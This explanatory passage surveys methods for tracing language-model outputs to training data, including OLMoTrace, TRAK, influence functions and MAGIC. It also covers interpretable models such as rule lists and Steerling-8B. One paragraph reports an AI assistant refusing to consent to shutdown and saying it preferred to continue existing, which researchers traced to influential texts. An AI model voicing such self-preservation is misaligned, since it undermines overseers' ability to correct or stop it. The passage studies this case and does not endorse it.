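Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced a tool of the same name for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. For the largest OLMo model it supports, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). It works in five steps:

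1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and is as long as possible. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the stretches that are least likely by chance, which favours long ones with rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response.

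The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response because the developers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically beforehand, like entries in a dictionary.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition maths problem, and the tool finds one step of the calculation word for word in the training data. The model had therefore seen that step, but it might have done the same arithmetic without that document. A matching web page can also be wrong.

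Matches may also cover only the less important parts of a response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in its reasoning and about 1% were in its decisions. The decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference.

The absence of a match is also weak evidence, since a small change of wording can prevent one. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets but often failed to find the true source of longer ones when someone had renamed the variables.

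### Texts that the model represents as similar

Comparing activations can find paraphrases that a word search misses. The assessor runs the output and each training text through the model, saves the activations and lists the texts whose activations are closest to the output's. Steerling-8B uses this kind of comparison to retrieve training texts.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested in *TRAK* whether such neighbours also cause the model's output. They used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions by giving matching pairs similar representations. For each of 100 pairs, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model. Removing the nearest neighbours lowered the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.11, while removing the examples ranked highest by their causal method, TRAK, lowered it by 0.36.

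A text that states a fact may not be the reason a model gets that fact right. In another experiment, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts labeled with the facts each one stated. An ordinary word search was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But removing the texts TRAK chose and retraining the model lowered its accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for removing the search results and 12% for removing the texts that stated the facts.

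They suggest that the model may combine texts, such as one that places the largest pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern, so that a text about Bulgarians helps it predict that someone from Korea is Korean. A benchmark that rewards a tool for finding the text that states a fact therefore doesn't measure which texts caused the output. *DataDignity* (2026) uses the word "attribution" in its subtitle, but its benchmark measures this kind of retrieval. The paper also found that search methods that work on plain questions can fail when the prompt is indirect or contains irrelevant material.

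### Datamodels

The most direct way to measure causes is to retrain many times. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers:

1. Choose a random half of the training images.
2. Train a network on them.
3. Record its output for a test image, measured as the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class.
4. Repeat with other random halves.
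5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which training images were present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

The fitted linear model is called a datamodel, and each of its weights estimates how much one training image contributes. The design is the same as ContextCite's, except that each run requires training a network.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. At 17 seconds each, that would take a single graphics processor about 59 days. The same networks are used for every test image, so tracing more outputs takes little extra computation. Predictions based on these networks correlated above 0.99 with the average outputs of newly trained networks. The researchers could make the classifier mislabel about half of the test images by removing, for each one, fewer than 200 chosen training images,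 or less than 0.4% of the data.

This is about as accurate as an answer can get, but it is impractical for a model that takes weeks to train.

### The linear datamodeling score

Cheaper methods need checking against retraining, and the usual check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The assessor retrains the model on random subsets of the data, adds up a method's scores for the examples in each subset, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual outputs:

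LDS = rank correlation of Σ_(i in S) τ_i with f(S), over many subsets S

Here τ_i is the score of example *i*, and f(S) is the output of the model trained on subset *S*.

Suppose the lender fine-tunes a language model on loan files from four branches. A method estimates that the files contribute 0.5 (branch A), 0.3 (B), 0.1 (C) and −0.2 (D) to the log odds of refusing our applicant. The lender then retrains the model once on each of five pairs of branches.

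| Branches used | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual log odds | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| C and D | −0.1 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The score is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 is the average for a random order. Real tests use a hundred or more subsets and average the score over many outputs.

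The score depends only on the order of the effects, so a method that estimated every effect as ten times too small would still score 0.8. Checking whether the sizes are right requires comparing the actual values as well.

As with influence functions, adding up scores misses the joint effects of training data. In an example from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), an output appears only if the training data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. The four groups have equivalent roles, so a fair method gives them equal scores, and adding those scores predicts the same result for any two groups. But training on groups 1 and 3 produces the output, while training on groups 1 and 2 does not.

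The other common check is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the model, as Park and colleagues did. It should include a control in which the assessor removes the same number of randomly chosen examples and retrains.

### Estimating effects from gradients

TRAK avoids most of the retraining by treating a network as if it were a logistic regression. Its steps are:

1. Approximate the network by a straight-line function of its parameters, near their trained values. The gradient of the output for each example then plays the part of that example's features.
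2. Compress each gradient, which may have millions of entries, to a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Apply a formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero, so that the small ones disappear.

Before the averaging, the score of training example *i* for an output *z* is

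φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i × (1 − p_i)

where φ is a compressed gradient, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and p_i is the probability the network gives to example *i*'s correct answer. As in the basic influence formula, a matrix inverse sits between two gradients. An example that the network already gets right with near certainty scores close to zero, because it no longer pulls on the parameters.

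Park and colleagues report that TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average, though on CIFAR-10 that score was only about 0.36 with 100 networks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that TRAK may fail to separate influential examples from irrelevant ones if the compression leaves too few dimensions.

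*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries.

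The approximation, EK-FAC, first replaces the Hessian with a similar matrix that is easier to invert and adds damping. It then treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. In the example, each of these smaller matrices has only a million entries. A final correction adjusts the size of the combined matrix along each of its main directions.

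The researchers still had to calculate a gradient for every candidate text. To save time, they picked candidates with a word search and processed dozens of outputs together, but they could search only a fraction of the training data.

In one case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing," but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Texts had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

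These results are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues did not check them against models retrained without the texts. They compared them with how the finished model would change if a text had more weight while the model stayed close to its current parameters and outputs. A text that mattered early in training, when a skill was forming, could therefore score low. The calculations also covered only part of each layer.

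### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence exactly instead of approximating it. They fix every random choice in training, so that the same data always produce the same model. They then give each training example a weight of 1 and work out how the output would respond to a small change in that weight:

1. Train the model, saving enough states to reconstruct every step.
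2. Calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back one step, and calculate how the weight of each example in that step affected the output.
4. Carry the gradient back through the step, and repeat until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's contributions.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0. It is trained on the target 4 and then the target 6, and each step moves the parameter halfway to the target, first to 2 and then to 4. The second step moves the parameter by 2, so the target 6 gets a score of 2. The first step also moves it by 2, but the second step halves the effect of that movement, so the target 4 gets a score of 1. Retraining without the target 4 lowers the final value from 4 to 3, and retraining without the target 6 lowers it from 4 to 2, so each score is correct for removing one target. Removing both lowers the final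 value by 4, to 0, although the scores add up to 3.

When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The score falls as more data is removed, for the same reason that the two scores in the small example don't add up.

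*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, using 50 test texts and 400 retrained models.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training, each treated as constant | 0.387 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
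| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

One removal test used a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on texts about biology with possible uses in weapons. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

MAGIC's main drawback is that each output needs its own pass back through training, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. For one output of a small image classifier, this pass takes about 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. But TRAK and EK-FAC need little extra compute to trace more outputs, while tracing 500 outputs with MAGIC takes as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

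Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried sharing passes between outputs in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). With 50 passes for 500 outputs, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.34 for an image classifier and from 0.995 to 0.39 for a language model. For now, an assessor should probably use MAGIC only for a few important outputs.

### Full training runs

MAGIC's best results are for fine-tuning or short training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested it on language models they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step back through training. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies it by about 10⁵³, too large for standard 32-bit numbers, and 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the gradient's size produced usable numbers, but the LDS was only 0.17 and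 0.22 in two runs, close to chance.

The method worked when applied to only 100 training steps at a time. In four such windows of a larger model's training, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. These scores cover only the texts in each window and take what the model learned earlier as given.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, also found that errors grow with the length of training and with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Another error, which is easier to fix, arises because many methods that follow the training steps assume plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B,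 a language model with about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

### Randomness, stages and small contributions

An example's effect depends on the training run. If the one-parameter model sees the target 6 before the target 4, it ends at 3.5 instead of 4, and the effect of the target 4 falls from 1 to 0.5. In a real run, the order of the data and the starting parameters are usually random. An assessor therefore has to decide whether to measure an example's effect on one particular model or its average effect across models trained in this way. MAGIC estimates the first, and datamodels and TRAK estimate the second.

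In the arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues compared scores for the same blocks of text in different runs. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so a block's score in one run barely predicted its score in another. A document may therefore cause an output in one model but not in another trained on the same data. The patterns for types of data, such as worked examples and plain arithmetic facts, did repeat across runs.

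Developers also train language models in several stages. For the OLMo model, the first stage used about 4.6 trillion tokens, and the last, which trained it to follow instructions, used 1.6 billion. OLMoTrace searches all the stages, but the causal methods usually cover one. Grosse and colleagues studied only the first stage, although the assistant in their shutdown example had also been fine-tuned. A method that covers only fine-tuning can't trace outputs to the earlier texts from which the model first learned a fact.

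Grosse and colleagues found that influence on a model's outputs was spread over many training texts instead of a handful. Suppose 5,000 texts each add 0.001 to the log odds of an answer. Together they add 5, but the top ten add only 0.01, or 0.2% of the total. An assessor who reports the top ten should also estimate how much of the total effect they account for. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution gets worse when the training data contain redundant texts.

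Measuring the effect of a whole type of data often makes more sense than scoring individual texts. Lee and colleagues removed one type at a time from part of the training and tested the model on 200 new arithmetic problems. The model solved none without the worked examples, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Adding up the worked examples' individual scores would not have predicted this result. Those scores averaged close to zero because many of the examples were among the most helpful texts and about as many were among the most harmful. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so part of the effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic.

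### Assessing a model without its training data

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so an outside assessor cannot search it or retrain the model without parts of it. The other tracing methods they can use depend on the access they have.

An assessor who has only the model's answers can sometimes show that a text was in the training data. If the model continues a long and unusual passage word for word without looking it up, it almost certainly trained on a copy. The test doesn't show which copy, or whether the passage affected any other answer. A failure to continue the passage proves little, because models don't memorise most of their training data. A web search for the model's wording can find pages that contain it, but can't show whether the developer used them.

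An assessor who has the weights can also compare activations and calculate gradients for texts they choose. Influence functions can then estimate how training on such a text would change the model, but this doesn't show that the model was trained on it. EK-FAC also needs a sample of training data to build its matrices, so the assessor has to use public text instead, which introduces some error. MAGIC and SOURCE need records of the training steps. Quirke and colleagues point out that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final weights, outsiders can use these methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

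An assessor could also train a smaller model on public data twice, with and without a certain type of text. Comparing the results shows how that text can affect a model of that kind, but gives only indirect evidence about the closed model.

Stronger evidence requires the developer's cooperation. The developer can keep the data private and still run a search or a removal test that the assessor designs. Before the test, the assessor should choose the texts and write down the predicted change. The assessor should also ask for the result of removing the same amount of randomly chosen data. If retraining the whole model is too expensive, they can agree to test only the fine-tuning stage and limit the claim to it.

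## Choosing between a simple model, added methods and a model built to be interpretable

An organisation that needs answers to the four questions can use a simple model, add methods to a complex one, or train a complex model so that some of the questions can be answered without added methods. A simple model may be less accurate, somebody has to check the answers that added methods give, and building interpretability into a complex model adds constraints and work to its training.

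### The case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for a simple model wherever a decision deeply affects people's lives, as in parole or medicine. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if it is secret. If an explanation matched such a model everywhere, she reasons, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

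An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using features the model doesn't use. COMPAS is a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a nonzero weight, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, race was a proxy for those features in ProPublica's model and was not an input to COMPAS.

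COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a rule list that performs about as well on records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict an arrest.
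3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program that found this list, CORELS, searches for the rules that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it removes errors on at least 1% of the cases. Searches like this are hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward data.

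Rudin suggests that the law could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce because nobody has to prove that no good interpretable model exists.

### Many models for the same data

Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist because of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. She suspects that this set is often large, since quite different algorithms tend to perform similarly. A large and varied set probably includes a model that people can read.

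The earlier example with credit limits shows how such a set arises. Every past borrower had a credit limit equal to a quarter of their income, so these two formulas give each of them the same score:

- *s* = 0.02 × income
- *s* = 0.08 × credit limit

The network that subtracts 2 when the limit exceeds half of income also gives the same results as the formulas for every past borrower. The lender therefore loses no measured accuracy by choosing a formula over the network.

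But the two formulas give different scores for new cases. Someone with an income of 20 and a limit of 20 scores 0.4 under the first and 1.6 under the second. An extra 10,000 of income adds 0.2 under the first and nothing under the second. Reading a model shows how that model works, but an equally accurate one could work differently. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which the same feature had contributions of opposite sign in models with nearly identical accuracy.

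The Rashomon argument is also a conjecture. A large set of equally accurate models can contain none short enough to read, particularly when the inputs are pixels or words. Rudin's other argument, that explanations must be wrong, applies to explanations meant to represent the whole model. An assessor who changes an applicant's income and reruns the network learns exactly how that change affects the output, which is a narrower question. Rudin considers such answers insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because a judge or doctor often has to combine the model's output with facts it never received. A judge who can read the model's rules can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge, which no single what-if answer would show.

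A readable model isn't automatically safe to use either. In the apartment experiments, people were worse at correcting an absurd price when they could see the model's weights.

### How much accuracy simple models lose

Rudin wrote that, for structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but an additive model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

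*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test, comparing 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees and usually includes some pair terms. The ratings work like chess ratings. A default random forest, which averages many trees, has 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on 10 datasets for every one it loses. The last column shows how much lower the best model's error was than each model's, on average across the datasets.

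| Model, tuned and combined over several settings | Type | Rating | Best model's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |
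| Nearest neighbours | Stored examples | 684 | 45.3% |

LightGBM's lead of 240 points over the EBM means it should win on about 80% of datasets, but the EBM's typical loss in accuracy is smaller than that suggests. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC, so if an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, a best model with 14.4% less error has an AUC of 0.914. An EBM was the most accurate model on two of the 51 datasets, and TabPFNv2, a pretrained network for small tables, was the most accurate on 16.

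Additive models usually lose a little accuracy, and linear models and nearest neighbours lose much more. This counts against Rudin's claim as a general rule, but the benchmark leaves out the advantage she emphasises most, which is that people can read an interpretable model's results and use them to improve the data. Erickson and colleagues used each dataset's features as they were. When Rudin worked on predicting faults in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and repairing the data improved it significantly. The benchmark also draws training and test cases at random from the same pool, so the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model would have raised the model's score.

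Erickson and colleagues did not include rule lists or small trees, so the results don't show how those models compare. An EBM can also have too many curves for anyone to read, since one of the datasets has more than 1,700 features. The benchmark normally averages eight copies of a model fitted to different parts of the data, and a lender would have to combine their curves into one set before anyone could read them.

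### How Steerling-8B works

Simple models are less suited to text and images, because one pixel or word means little by itself. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and add up the similarities. They were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained from scratch, is a much larger attempt to build an interpretable model for text.

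At each position, an ordinary language model summarises the text as a list of numbers, *h*, and turns it into a score for every possible token. The score for token *y* is *h* · W_y, where W_y is that token's own list of weights. Steerling-8B first splits *h* into three parts:

h = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j + ε

The first sum covers 33,732 labeled concepts. Each has a direction K_i and an activation k_i between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of how strongly the concept is present. The second sum covers about 101,000 concepts that the model learns in training without labels. The remainder, ε, is the part that neither sum covers. Multiplying each part by W_y splits the score into the same three parts.

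Suppose the score for the word "loan" is 5.0. The concept "consumer credit" has an activation of 0.9, and multiplying its direction by the word's weights gives 2, so it contributes 1.8. Other labeled concepts contribute 0.7, unlabeled ones 1.9 and the remainder 0.6. If someone sets "consumer credit" to zero and keeps everything else fixed, the score falls to exactly 3.2.

The parts would add up to exactly 5.0 even if the concepts were random directions, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The size of the remainder's contribution matters more. To discourage the model from relying on the remainder, the developers randomly suppressed it during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. In the base model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. That figure combines labeled and unlabeled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of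 an answer people can interpret.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the layer that had no remainder and forced everything through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested that option again in small models, but it reduced capability enough that they kept the remainder.

The labels came from other language models. One wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, a program grouped similar tags, and a language model named the groups. The team then trained an annotator to label the whole training corpus. The labels apply to passages, not words, so training compares each label with the chance that the concept appears at least once in the passage:

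1 − Π (1 − k_t)

k_t is the concept's activation at token *t*. For example, activations of 0.5 at two tokens give 0.75. Other penalties push the unlabeled concepts to capture what the labeled ones miss and not repeat them.

### What it costs

The concept layer makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. This is the basis for the claim that it comes within about 10% of its peers. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but scored far below OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of five peers.

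These comparisons mix the effect of the concept layer with differences in data, compute and design. A fairer test compares the same network with and without the layer. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes for each of two kinds of language model and found nearly overlapping accuracy curves, with a small constant penalty. Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer layer and also found a small offset. Their fits to small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72, which is reasonable evidence that the penalty stays modest up to this size. Labeling more than a trillion tokens before training starts is additional work that the parameter count leaves out.

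### Steerling-8B on the four criteria

**Counterfactual feature changes.** As with other language models, anyone can change a word and run the model again. The list of concept contributions doesn't predict the new answer, because it explains the score only for the current text. A changed word can change every activation, and the activations are computed by an opaque network of billions of weights.

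Steerling-8B's design helps most with withholding a feature. Training on texts with hidden words taught the model to treat a mask token as "no information here", so masking a word is a valid test. Its built-in scores for input words instead come from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's slope along a path from the mask to the actual word. The points in between are blends of the two, which the model never saw in training, so masking the word and running the model again is the safer test.

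**Editability.** A user can strengthen a concept by adding its direction to the model's activations in several layers. To test this, the developers picked 72 concepts at random and had a language model grade the resulting text from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, first stage of training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
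| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The first three rows use the same version of the model. Steering produced more of the concept than a prompt did but damaged the text more. The exact sum doesn't predict these results, because the added direction passes through more layers before it reaches the scores. The benchmark doesn't test whether related answers change or unrelated ones stay the same.

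**Data attribution.** The retrieval finds similar training texts, which are not necessarily the ones that influenced the output. It also searches the model's own representations only indirectly. The index holds lists of numbers from the annotator, a different model, so a small network first translates Steerling-8B's activations into the annotator's format. The index found a passage's own entry among the top ten results 96.8% of the time, which shows that the compressed search works but not that the translation is faithful. To find out whether a text caused an output, an assessor still needs the removal tests or gradient methods used for any other model.

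### Whether the labels describe the model

Penalties for disagreeing with labels could teach a model to display the right labels while it computes its answers some other way. The human study does little to rule this out, because it used word lists drawn from the training text and not from the model's variables. Nine people saw lists for 100 labels, each made up of words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They judged that 55% of the lists formed a recognisable concept and 17% were incoherent. For 34 of the labels, eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words. The generated labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The labels are therefore good names for groups of passages.

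The reported measure of concept detection is also weak evidence. Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002. The annotator gave each held-out passage only about 8 of the 33,732 labels, so a model that gave every label that same average probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

The steering results are better evidence, because a variable used only for display would not change the text. Adding a concept's direction raised its score from 0.03 to 1.07 before the developers had trained the model to respond to steering. Yet about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active at any strength. The developers then added training that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for writing words associated with it. Later steering scores are partly a result of this training, so they are weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the concept. In a short comparison,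 though, a model without the extra training scored 1.21 for concept presence, against 1.24 with it, so the training mainly improved the quality of the text.

Steering shows that a variable affects the output roughly as its label describes, but it doesn't show that the label is complete. When the developers subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, and they had to add a correction that only lowers scores.

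Madsen and colleagues accept that concepts can carry information beyond their labels, which they call leakage. They attribute it to the model's main task of predicting text, because training favours any activation that helps with this, whatever its label. Early in training they limited the problem by often replacing the model's activations with the correct labels, but they phased this out so that the model would learn to work with its own estimates. Their independence penalty covers only overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, and that overlap nearly doubled after instruction training. The penalty would not detect a "sports" variable that also carried information about gender. An assessor could test for that by checking whether the variable's activation predicts the gender of the people in passages that all have the "sports" label.

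The concepts are therefore not just for show, but the objection is right that a label may not fully describe its variable.

### Making the connections readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made a different part of the network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they forced almost all of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each internal unit connected to only a few others. They then removed every unit that a given task didn't need and studied what remained.

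One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects the opening quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the position where the text ends. The circuit can do the task alone, and the model fails without it. For the simple tasks studied, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

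The concept layer in Steerling-8B shows which concepts go into the final score but not how each concept is calculated. A sparse circuit shows the calculation itself, so it is more useful for predicting the effect of a feature change or choosing where to edit. For example, a reader can tell from the circuit that changing the opening mark will change the closing one. But the weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of equal ability, and the readable ones are tiny by current standards. For now, they are useful for studying how networks compute but aren't practical for a lender or a hospital. They also don't help trace outputs to training data.

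### An order for the decision

**The choice depends on which criteria the use requires.** A lender that must explain refusals needs to predict how feature changes affect the model's decisions. A hospital whose laboratory results often arrive late needs to know what the model does without them, and a hospital that changes its treatments must be able to correct the model. A publisher that suspects a model of relying on its articles needs data attribution. Few uses need all four criteria, and meeting each one takes extra work.

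When the data is a table with meaningful features, one can test whether a simple model is accurate enough by fitting a short linear model, an additive model and a rule list to the same data as the best complex model, then comparing them all on the same held-out cases. The difference in accuracy should be expressed as a number of decisions. For example, if a lender's complex model would prevent 5 more bad loans in 10,000, the lender can weigh that against the harm of refusals it can't properly explain. The lender should try repairing the data and features before it concludes that the simple model is worse. It should also check that the intended readers can predict the simple model's outputs, which they may not be able to do if the model has hundreds of terms. If the simple model passes both tests, the lender can also edit it by hand and quickly refit it with any group of past borrowers left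 out.

**Otherwise, the developer should add methods that meet the required criteria.** Some of these need preparation before training. A model that must handle missing inputs should be trained with some inputs missing, and tracing outputs to data is much easier if the developer has kept the data, the random choices and the intermediate states. Other methods, such as what-if runs and fine-tuning on corrections, can be added after training. A model like Steerling-8B makes sense if the task involves text, if masking or steering by concept would answer a required question, and if its lower scores are acceptable. The assessor should test the model's built-in answers in the same way as answers from any added method.
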